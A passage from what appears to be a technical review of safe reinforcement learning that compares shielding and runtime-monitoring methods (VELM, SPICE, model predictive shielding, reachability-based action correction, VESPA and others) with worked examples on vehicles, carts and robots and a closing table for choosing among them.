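A short horizon can let the agent enter a state from which no action is safe. The vehicle that has to stop before a wall at position 10, for example, can brake at 4 m/s². If it is at position 8.4 and travelling at 4 m/s, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, five steps of full braking will take it to position 9.9, so a five-step check finds a safe sequence. But the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1.6, so it will hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s. A ten-step check would have made it brake at position 8. In the experiments, a horizon of one step was usually unsafe, and violations on the obstacle task fell steadily as the horizon grew.

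On acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d, however, very long horizons increased the number of violations. The shield has to choose the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the prediction errors add up. Suppose a cart must stay between 0 and 1 m/s and each prediction can be wrong by 0.1 m/s in either direction. After six steps the range of possible speeds is 1.2 m/s wide, so no sequence of six actions passes the check. But a controller that measures the speed v after each step and accelerates at 10 × (0.5 − v) can keep the cart between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s indefinitely, because it corrects the error at every step.

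When no sequence passes, SPICE uses a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the agent safe, so an overcautious check can cause the accidents it should prevent. Anderson and colleagues used a horizon of five steps for every task. This worked well on most of them, though they note that adjusting the horizon for each task could improve the results.

### Proving whole episodes safe on a learned formula

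VELM (Verified Exploration through Learned Models), which Wang and Zhu introduced in 2024, avoids this accumulation by proving that a controller responding to the current state is safe for the whole episode. Its learned model is a formula because sets of reachable states grow much more slowly with a formula than with a neural network. A search program combines sums, products, quotients, sines and cosines until the result fits the recorded data. For cart-pole, the formula for the pole's angular velocity includes the term 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58). Since 1.58 is nearly π/2, this term is almost the same as 0.3 sin θ, the effect of gravity on a leaning pole.

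Verifying the neural network in this model would still be too hard. VELM therefore trains a simpler controller to imitate it, with a separate linear formula for each time step t:

action = K_t × state + b_t.

The training loss is the distance between the controller's actions and the network's, plus a penalty if the controller's reachable states overlap the unsafe region. The weight of the penalty increases until the verifier finds no overlap. The result is the sets S₀, S₁, …, S_H, where S_t contains every state the controller could reach after t steps and H is the episode length.

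These sets replace the invariant. At step t, the monitor accepts the network's action if all predicted next states lie in a single set from S₀ to S_{t+1}. Otherwise the linear controller acts, using the formula for a set that contains the current state. The controller is proven safe for H − i more steps from any state in S_i, so at step t, any set S_i with i ≤ t covers the rest of the episode.

The published algorithm doesn't apply this limit when the linear controller takes over. It uses the highest-numbered set that contains the state, which might be S_H even in the middle of an episode, and S_H has no formula. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case. Anyone implementing VELM can fix this by considering only the sets up to S_t.

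With this correction, the agent is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^t, for every t up to the end of the episode. The theorem assumes that, for every state and action, the formula and its error margin contain the real next state with probability at least 1 − δ_M. Fitting the margin to recorded data does not establish a value for δ_M. Wang and Zhu also give a loose formula for the permitted model error, this time with exp(H). As in SPICE, the first policy runs without a shield and has no guarantee.

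Across ten tasks with five seeds each, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none after the first policy. The difference was large on strongly nonlinear tasks such as cart-pole, where a linear model is a poor approximation. On cart-pole, SPICE's shield intervened in 81% of steps and VELM's in 12%.

On nine of the tasks, VELM's rewards were about as high as those of SAC without a safety layer. The exception was LALO20, a model of a molecular network with seven state variables, where the starting states lie close to the unsafe region. The shield acted in 49% of steps there, and VELM's reward was lower than SAC's.

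Building the shields took 28% of the running time on average, and learning the models took 9%. On the obstacle task, the whole run took about 12 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for Revel. This comparison is rough because the computers and the amount of training differed, but it suggests that verification on a learned model need not be slower than Revel's projections.

### Starting with several candidate models

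Engineers often know roughly how a machine behaves, even if they cannot write one accurate model. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), use this knowledge to keep the agent safe from the first action onward. Their agent starts with a finite list of models, each with a controller and a safety proof. It takes an action only if the action is safe in every model still on the list. After each step, it removes the models that the observed result contradicts.

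For example, suppose a cart is travelling at 0.9 m/s, the limit is 1 m/s, and nobody knows how strongly the cart's motor responds. At each step, the action a changes the speed from v to v + 0.1pa, plus or minus 0.01 m/s, where p is the strength of the motor's response and may be 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Value of p | Largest safe acceleration command | Next speed if the command is 0.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 m/s² | 0.91 to 0.93 m/s |
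| 1 | 0.9 m/s² | 0.93 to 0.95 m/s |
| 2 | 0.45 m/s² | 0.97 to 0.99 m/s |

At first, the agent can command at most 0.45 m/s². If it commands 0.4 and measures a speed of 0.94 m/s, only p = 1 remains on the list. The largest safe command at this speed is then 0.5 m/s², whereas it would be 0.25 if p = 2 were still possible. A command of 0 would not have ruled out any model, because all three predict the same result. Fulton and Platzer therefore also describe a version in which the agent favours actions for which the models predict different results. If every state has a safe action that would rule out a given wrong model, this version eventually removes that model with probability 1.

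The safety proof covers the entire run from the first step and allows no probability of failure, but it assumes that the true model is on the list. If p were really 3, the command of 0.4 would take the cart to between 1.01 and 1.03 m/s before the agent could rule out any model. To make omissions less likely, Fulton and Platzer provide procedures that modify an existing model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move.

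The method was tested on cruise control with an unknown multiplier, like p, that could change between episodes. Its agent had no crashes in 1,000 episodes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204.

### One proof for a whole range of models

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) handles unknown quantities that may take any value in a range, which a finite list cannot cover. Its safety proof represents these quantities as symbols and holds for any correct bounds on them, so the agent can tighten the bounds from its measurements without running a verifier again.

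One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a certain point. In a simplified version, its brakes can slow it by B, but an unknown push, such as a slope, adds up to φ̄ to its acceleration. From speed v, the train needs at most

v² / (2(B − φ̄))

metres to stop. At 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s² and a cautious bound of 0.5 m/s² on the push, the shield has to reserve 400 metres. If measurements lower the bound to 0.1, it needs only 222.

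The measurements are noisy, so every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and the agent accepts a risk of one in 100 million. With one measurement, it has to add 0.56 m/s² to the measured value, which makes the new bound useless here. If it averages 100 measurements, it adds only 0.056 m/s². The agent adds up the risks of the new bounds and stops updating them when the total reaches a fixed limit. The shield then keeps using the last bounds.

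The agent must choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and get an overly optimistic bound. It also cannot reuse a measurement at a later time step, because earlier readings may have influenced where the train went next. A separate learned policy determines when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. If this policy is poor, the bounds stay loose, but the proof still holds.

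When the bounds tighten, the shield's invariant can grow but not shrink, so a state inside it before an update is still inside it afterwards. Revel's projections lack this property, which is why replacing its shield in the middle of an episode can be dangerous.

Feng and colleagues prove that, from the first step and however long the run lasts, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the safety budget. This guarantee requires equations of the right form, correct initial bounds, a starting state in the invariant and a correct description of the measurement noise. Someone also has to write the proof, and a computer can complete only some of these proofs automatically.

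They compared three kinds of agent on four tasks. The table gives the results for three of them.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

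Neither shield allowed any crashes during training or testing. Adaptive bounds recovered much of the return lost to caution. The river task is an extreme case because the robot does not know where the bridge is. It could not learn the task with fixed bounds, but with adaptive bounds it learned to go to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

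On the river and aircraft tasks, each episode had its own risk budget of one in ten million. These budgets add up over training, but even 10,000 episodes would give a total risk of at most 0.1%.

### Sampling a simulator before training

Some systems have no useful equations but a limited number of states, such as a robot on a grid. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for these systems from sampled transitions. They do the sampling in a simulator before training starts:

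1. Try every action in every state many times, and count how often each next state follows.
2. Turn each count into an interval that contains the true transition probability with high confidence.
3. Compute the smallest risk of a violation that the agent can achieve from each state if every probability takes its worst value within its interval.
4. Train the agent behind a shield that uses these worst-case risks.

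The intervals narrow as the number of samples grows. Suppose the model has 1,000 transitions, and the agent has tried an action 100 times without ever landing on a certain dangerous square. A simple estimate of the probability of landing there is zero. But for all 1,000 intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, the upper limit on that probability has to be about 10%. If the agent still hasn't landed there after 1,000 tries, the limit falls to about 1%, and after 20,000 it is 0.05%.

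Counting alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, because a transition that has never been observed may still have a small probability. The user must either specify which transitions can occur or give a minimum probability for those that can. Given a minimum probability, the method can rule out unseen transitions once the observed ones account for nearly all the probability.

The shield starts with the permitted risk for a whole run and tracks how much is left. Suppose 5% remains, and an action has at most a 10% chance of leading to a square with a 30% risk of a violation. If all the other outcomes are safe, this action uses at most 3% and the shield allows it. An action with a 20% chance of reaching that square would use 6%, so the agent can choose it only as part of a random mixture with safer actions.

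All the intervals are correct with 95% confidence. If they are, every policy that the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation in one run below the permitted level, starting from the first step of shielded training. But the permitted risk applies to each run separately and adds up over training, so the guarantee is much weaker than Revel's. The sampling stage is unprotected because it tries every action in every state. That is harmless in a simulator, but a physical machine would need data from earlier safe operation, which may not cover every action. The simulator must also match the real system's transition probabilities.

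Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the best return achievable with the shield approaches that of the best safe policy. In their experiments on three kinds of task, returns rose with the number of samples and came close to those achieved with a fully known model. With too few samples, the intervals on one version of Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

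Shields built from simple estimates, without intervals, often had higher returns but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The shields with intervals met that level in every test. However, each measurement used only 15 test episodes for each of three seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true risk of more than 6%, so the evidence that these shields keep small risks below their limit comes from the proof.

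## Other ways to keep training safe, and how to choose among them

Revel rebuilds its shield because a handwritten program is usually cautious, and the network cannot explore beyond that program's invariant. Other methods that also use a model of the environment avoid this rebuilding. Some compute or prove a less restrictive rule before training starts, and others check each action separately while the agent runs.

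### Shields computed from a finite model

If the environment has a finite number of states and actions, an algorithm can find in advance every state from which the agent can stay safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) built static shields this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The user supplies a finite model and a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the worst next state the model allows.

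Take a robot that drives along a row of squares towards a wall, at a speed between 0 and 3 squares per step. In each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it, and then it moves at the new speed. The algorithm works by elimination:

1. Remove each state in which every action causes an immediate crash. At speed 3, even braking moves the robot two squares, so speed 3 with zero or one free square ahead is out. So is speed 2 with no free square.
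2. Remove each state in which every action leads to a crash or to a removed state. At speed 3 with two free squares, braking leads to speed 2 with no free square, so this state is out too.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The robot can therefore stay safe at speed 3 if it has at least three free squares, and at speed 2 if it has at least one. The finished shield blocks any action that could take the robot out of these safe states. At speed 2 with four free squares, it blocks acceleration, which would lead to speed 3 with one free square, but lets the robot keep its speed.

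The algorithm removes only states from which no policy can guarantee safety, so the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls this property maximal permissiveness. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are environments with states, actions and transition probabilities.) Rebuilding such a shield during training would gain nothing, because the network already has as much freedom as the model permits.

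The main obstacle is the number of states. A continuous system needs a grid of cells, and the number of cells multiplies with every added variable. Until recently, users also had to write their own code to connect a shield to a learning algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that links their shield-building tool, Tempest, to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for learning environments. The user supplies four things:

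- a model in the PRISM language, which can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety;
- a safety property;
- a risk threshold, δ;
- a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model.

Before training, the library computes a risk for every state and action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a later violation from s′).

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most δ. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle such a list. A post-shield works with any algorithm and replaces a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. If other actors share the environment, the library can assume they behave in the worst possible way.

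Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent crossed slippery squares beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it achieved high rewards early and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it reached reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It learned this quickly with a threshold of zero, but never learned to avoid the adversary reliably without a shield. The library writes the PRISM model automatically for grid worlds like these, but users must write it themselves for other environments. Tempest also has to list every state, so it only works for small models.

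### Allowing a small probability of harm

A threshold above zero limits the risk of each action, not the risk of a whole run. Suppose an agent can either stand still safely or take an action that has a 4% chance of ending in lava and otherwise leaves it where it was. With δ = 5%, the shield allows the risky action every time, and an agent that takes it 50 times has an 87% chance of falling in. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but their risk calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action, which an exploring agent doesn't do. Heck and colleagues make the same criticism of related shields, which compare an action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state.

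They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on the risk of a whole run without interfering with at least one safe policy. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability, and each contains a shortcut that always ends in an accident. The permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts meets this limit exactly, while a policy that takes both always has an accident. When the robot reaches the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right corridor. If it allows both shortcuts, it permits the policy that takes both, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

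Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything the agent might have done elsewhere. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions a worst-case shield allows. An optimistic shield assumes the best, blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions and has a weaker guarantee. A more useful design starts with a cautious shield and gradually permits more, using records of the agent's past situations and choices. It can loosen the shield while the agent runs, and the limit on the whole run's risk holds at every stage. However, a permissive shield may need a very large set of records.

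### Monitors from a proof about continuous motion

Some physical machines have equations of motion simple enough that an engineer can prove the machine safe without a grid. The engineer models the machine as a hybrid system, which combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion, and writes a loose control rule, for instance that a vehicle may always brake but may accelerate only under a certain condition. A theorem prover then checks, usually with some human guidance, that every controller that follows the rule is safe. Fulton and Platzer used such proofs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), before their work on lists of candidate models.

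For a vehicle approaching a wall, let A be its acceleration, B its braking and t the time between decisions. At speed v, it may accelerate if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(At²/2 + vt).

The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed. The second adds the distance the vehicle covers while it accelerates and the extra braking distance its higher speed requires. At 4 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 4 m/s² and t = 0.1 seconds, the limit is 2.615 metres. The vehicle would reach 4.2 m/s after travelling 0.41 metres and then need 2.205 metres to stop.

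Such a proof treats A, B and t as symbols, so it covers all their positive values. It also covers every moment between decisions and a run of any length. Software turns the rule into a monitor that evaluates the formula before each action, and the agent learns by choosing among the actions the monitor accepts. Another monitor checks whether the machine's observed motion agrees with the equations. If the motion doesn't agree, the proof no longer applies, and the agent tries to return to states where the equations are accurate.

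How much the monitor restricts learning depends on its rule. The condition above blocks acceleration only when the vehicle could not stop afterwards, so no new shield could safely allow more acceleration. An overcautious rule would limit exploration until someone wrote a better one and proved it safe.

### Simulating a backup policy before each action

A proof made in advance has to cover every state that the agent might visit, including every possible arrangement of obstacles. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, reduces this work by checking only the current state. (He also co-wrote the paper on VIPER.) Before each action, model predictive shielding does the following:

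1. Simulate the network's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup reaches a region where it is known to stay safe, without entering an unsafe state on the way, execute the network's action.
4. Otherwise, execute the backup's action.

The agent has to start in that region. After that, a backup can always recover it, because the agent never executes a network action that would lead to a state the backup can't recover it from.

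The backup has two parts. One keeps the robot near a resting point, such as a cart standing still with its pole upright, and an engineer must prove in advance that the robot stays safe there. The other drives the robot to the resting point. It needs no advance proof because the simulation tests it every time, so it can even be a neural network. The engineer could also improve this second part during training without a new proof, as long as the change is made in a state from which the new policy can recover. Revel's shields require the same precaution.

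Bastani trained a network in simulated runs of 200 steps to move a cart to the right while keeping the pole on it within 0.15 radians of vertical. Without a shield, the network was safe in 200-step runs, but almost none of the states it visited in 1,000-step runs were safe. With a shield that looked up to 100 steps ahead, every visited state was safe at both run lengths. When Bastani removed the part of the backup that returns the cart to rest, the cart hardly moved, because the shield could never let it leave the small region around the resting point.

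In these tests, the check protected an already trained policy, but the safety argument doesn't depend on the network, so the same check also works during training. Its main weakness is that it needs an exact, deterministic model, because a disturbance missing from the simulation can still cause a violation. Banerjee and colleagues cite later versions for systems with random disturbances. Bastani also approximated the cart-pole equations with polynomials to prove the resting region safe. He acknowledges that his theoretical guarantee doesn't hold for such approximations, but considers them accurate enough in practice.

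### Planning the recovery

A backup that only stops the robot can prevent it from learning its task. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, a robot had to reach a goal inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. Whenever it approached the first opening, model predictive shielding pushed it back outside. In one version of the task, most robots still had not passed the first wall by the end of training.

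Banerjee and colleagues' dynamic version, DMPS, uses the same check but plans a better recovery. When the check rejects an action, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximizes

Σ γ^i r_i + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n),

where the sum runs over the rewards r_0 to r_{n−1} and Q is the network's estimate of the return after the plan ends. The original backup must be able to recover the robot from every state that the plan passes through. The robot executes only the first action and then repeats the whole procedure. If the planner finds nothing, the backup acts. The training records contain both the rejected action, with a large penalty, and the action that replaced it, so the network can learn from the planner.

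The table compares the two versions' results, averaged over five seeds, on four of the eight tasks with moving obstacles. One robot can accelerate in any direction, and the other steers with two wheels.

| Task and robot | Shield actions per episode, original | Shield actions per episode, dynamic | Return, original | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
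| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick rotating walls, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Banerjee and colleagues report averages of 124.1 and 24.7 shield actions across all eight tasks, but their table gives 90.4 and 21.3. The table's figures match the 76% reduction they state elsewhere in the paper.

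The planner used a horizon of five steps and took 0.4 seconds on average each time the check triggered it. A vehicle at 4 m/s travels 1.6 metres in that time. The code was unoptimized Python on a single processor core, so faster versions should be possible. An engineer can also set a time limit and let the backup act when it expires, which affects performance but not safety. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with a horizon of n steps, the loss in return from recovery actions is of order γⁿ if the planner takes enough samples. This bound is weak for short plans. With γ = 0.99, going from five steps to ten only lowers γⁿ from 0.95 to 0.90.

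Banerjee and colleagues ran Revel only on the five tasks without moving obstacles, because a worst-case model of the others was hard to write. Its returns were low. On mountain-car, it scored 11.4, compared with 85.1 for the original version of model predictive shielding and 81.2 for the dynamic one. They write that both versions consistently outperformed Revel, but on obstacle2 Revel scored 9.3 and the original version −1.8. On road-2d, Revel's shield never acted, so interventions cannot explain why Revel scored 11.2 and the others 24.0. The learning algorithm, or the restart from a new shield after each projection, may be responsible.

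Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) apply a similar idea to finite states in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that most shields choose a replacement action at random or use a fixed controller, and so ignore the effect on later rewards. When their agent's policy could become unsafe within the next few steps, the agent simulates further learning with the shield on, then chooses the best safe action. In grid worlds, even short horizons could be enough to find the best path. Their method protects a trained agent after deployment and requires a separate safety controller.

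### Correcting an action to the nearest safe one

Both versions of model predictive shielding replace a rejected action completely. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, instead change it as little as possible. Their method computes all the states the system could reach with any permitted action, in a form that records which actions lead to which states.

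For the cart, suppose the acceleration can be anything from −5 to 5 m/s². Writing it as 5α, with α between −1 and 1, gives a next speed from 0.9 m/s of

0.9 + 0.5α + 0.01β,

where β, also between −1 and 1, stands for the disturbance. The speed must stay at or below 1 m/s for every β, so α can be at most 0.18 and the acceleration at most 0.9 m/s². If the network proposes 1 m/s², the shield reduces it to 0.9. In nonlinear systems, the reachable set becomes a polynomial in α and β, and the safe actions may form several separate regions. The shield then uses an optimization program to find the nearest safe action.

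The user must supply the equations of motion and bounds on the disturbances and measurement errors. Kochdumper and colleagues estimated these bounds from recorded drives of a small racecar. The proof covers a fixed planning horizon, which ranged from half a second to three seconds in their tests. As with SPICE, a system can reach the end of a short horizon with no safe action left. The guarantee extends to runs of any length only if every plan ends in a safe stop or another controller can take over.

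The results come from four systems:

- *Racecar.* The agent crashed into an obstacle without the shield and reached its goal with it. Each correction took 0.14 seconds on average.
- *Road traffic.* In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the shield reduced collisions from 10 to 0, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose slightly from 95.35% to 96.25%. Corrections took 0.043 seconds.
- *Quadrotor in a vertical plane.* Corrections took only 0.004 seconds because the safe actions formed a single convex region.
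- *Quadrotor in a tunnel.* The shield corrected 5,078 of 5,760 actions, by 1.13 m/s on average. An earlier reachability method intervened equally often, with an average correction of 1.22 m/s.

Only the quadrotor in the vertical plane was trained with the shield on. It never violated the safety requirement and learned its task in about 400,000 steps. An agent given only a penalty for violations needed two million steps and was still unsafe at the end. Small corrections leave the network more freedom to explore than a fixed backup does, but the learner may then need a penalty to move its proposals back into the safe region.

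### Exploring safely from camera images

The methods above take measurements such as distance and speed as given. A robot with a camera receives only an image, and no practical set of equations predicts every pixel of the next one. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by giving the network the whole image and the monitor the positions of the objects that matter for safety. An object detector, trained beforehand, finds these positions, and the monitor, derived from a hybrid-systems proof, uses them to determine which actions are safe. If the network chooses an unsafe action, a safe one replaces it.

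The engineer therefore needs a model of how the relevant objects move, but not of their appearance or the rest of the scene. In the researchers' simulated tests, the agent avoided all unsafe behaviour during training and still earned competitive rewards.

The safety proof is about positions, so it applies only if the detector finds every relevant object and locates it accurately enough. If the position error has a known limit, it is easy to add a margin for it. If the detector can overestimate the distance to the wall by up to 0.3 metres, the vehicle in the earlier example can accelerate only when the measured distance is at least 2.915 metres instead of 2.615. A margin does not help if the detector misses the wall.

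Testing can show only that misses are rare. By the rule applied earlier to P#, a detector that misses nothing in 1,000 independent test images could still have a miss rate of 0.3%, or about 300 misses in 100,000 training steps. So with a real camera, the guarantee for the whole system is only as strong as the evidence for the detector, even though the proof for the monitor is exact.

### VESPA: a verified result without protected training

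Like Revel, VESPA, which König and colleagues tested on cart-pole and mountain-car, alternates between learning and verification. But its guarantee covers only the policy that finally passes verification, for a limited number of steps, and not the initial training or the later adaptation.

VESPA starts from a decision tree that ordinary reinforcement learning has already produced. It traces each failed proof back to earlier states, where the agent can still prevent the violation, and resumes training there. The verifier then checks the new tree. VESPA goes back ten steps on cart-pole and all 200 on mountain-car, where an early mistake can make the car reach the goal late.

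VESPA doesn't shield the agent while it adapts, so the agent learns partly from actual violations. On cart-pole, it receives a reward of −100 when it enters an unsafe state. The method also needs to start episodes in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a physical machine. König and colleagues contrast VESPA with shielding, which requires a verified shield to stay in place after deployment.

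A new tree may replace the old one without a full proof. On cart-pole, the program keeps a new tree if its proof covers at least as many steps as the old one's. On mountain-car, it keeps a new tree if it can provably reach the goal from more starting positions than the old one. To adapt a deployed policy, an operator could leave it running, adapt a copy in simulation and switch only after the copy has passed.

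To find out how much the counterexamples help, König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starting states. On cart-pole, training from counterexamples reached an average of at least 85 proven steps after two rounds, while the ordinary version took ten rounds. The difference was smaller on mountain-car, where training from counterexamples produced a full proof in 53 of 60 runs and ordinary training in 46, so repeated training and verification account for most of that success. A typical verification took 180 seconds on cart-pole and 23 seconds on mountain-car.

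### Choosing a method

The table lists the main practical differences. The times come from different computers and tasks, so they show only the rough scale. All the methods except VESPA can protect the agent during training.

| Method | Actions | Model needed | Time per action | Offline proof | Readable final program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static shield from a finite model | Finite | Every state and possible transition | A table lookup | One computation, which grows with the number of states | No, the network remains |
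| Monitor from a hybrid-systems proof | Finite or continuous | Equations of motion and a control rule | A few formulas | One proof, often with expert help | The rule is readable, the network is not |
| The same monitor with a camera | Finite or continuous | Motion of the relevant objects, plus a reliable detector | Object detection and a few formulas | One proof, plus tests of the detector | The rule is readable, the network is not |
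| Model predictive shielding | Finite or continuous | An exact, deterministic simulator | Up to N simulated steps | Only for the region around a resting point | No |
| Dynamic version (DMPS) | Finite or continuous | The same simulator, with rewards | 0.4 s when the check rejects an action | The same | No |
| Reachability-based correction | Continuous | Equations with bounded disturbances | 0.004 to 0.14 s on average | Reachable sets, if computed in advance | No |
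| Revel | Continuous | A piecewise linear worst-case model | One check against the invariant | Repeated, up to several hours per run | Yes, if the last shield runs without the network |
| VESPA | Finite or continuous | Exact, deterministic equations | One pass through a tree | Repeated, typically 23 to 180 s each | Yes, a decision tree |

The time between actions rules out some methods. A controller that acts ten times per second has 0.1 seconds for each check. The average times for road traffic and the vertical quadrotor are within that limit, but those for the racecar and DMPS are not. A low average is not enough, because a single late result can cause an accident. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed time for the calculation and predicting where the system could be when that time ends. If the calculation overruns, the controller continues with its last safe plan. Revel's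 monitor and the hybrid-systems monitor avoid most of this problem because they evaluate only a few inequalities.

A static shield is enough when it already allows everything a good policy needs. A worst-case shield from an accurate finite model always meets this condition. For a handwritten shield, an engineer can train a network in simulation without the shield and measure how often its safe, successful runs leave the invariant. If they rarely do, new shields would help little, which may be why Revel did no better than a static shield on six of its ten tasks.

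An online check is better when obstacles move or change from run to run, since a new arrangement needs no new offline proof. The machine must have enough computing time and an accurate model. If disturbances are important, the check has to use reachable sets instead of a single simulation. It also needs a strong enough backup or a long enough planning horizon to let the network explore and learn.

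Rebuilding the shield is worth hours of computing when the first invariant excludes states that a good policy must visit and nobody can write a better program directly. It is more worthwhile if the hardware is too slow for online checks, if many machines will use the finished shield, or if an inspector has to read the final program. The engineer can run one projection before deciding whether to run all five, and it makes sense to continue only if the new invariant includes more of the states that the old monitor kept the network from reaching.
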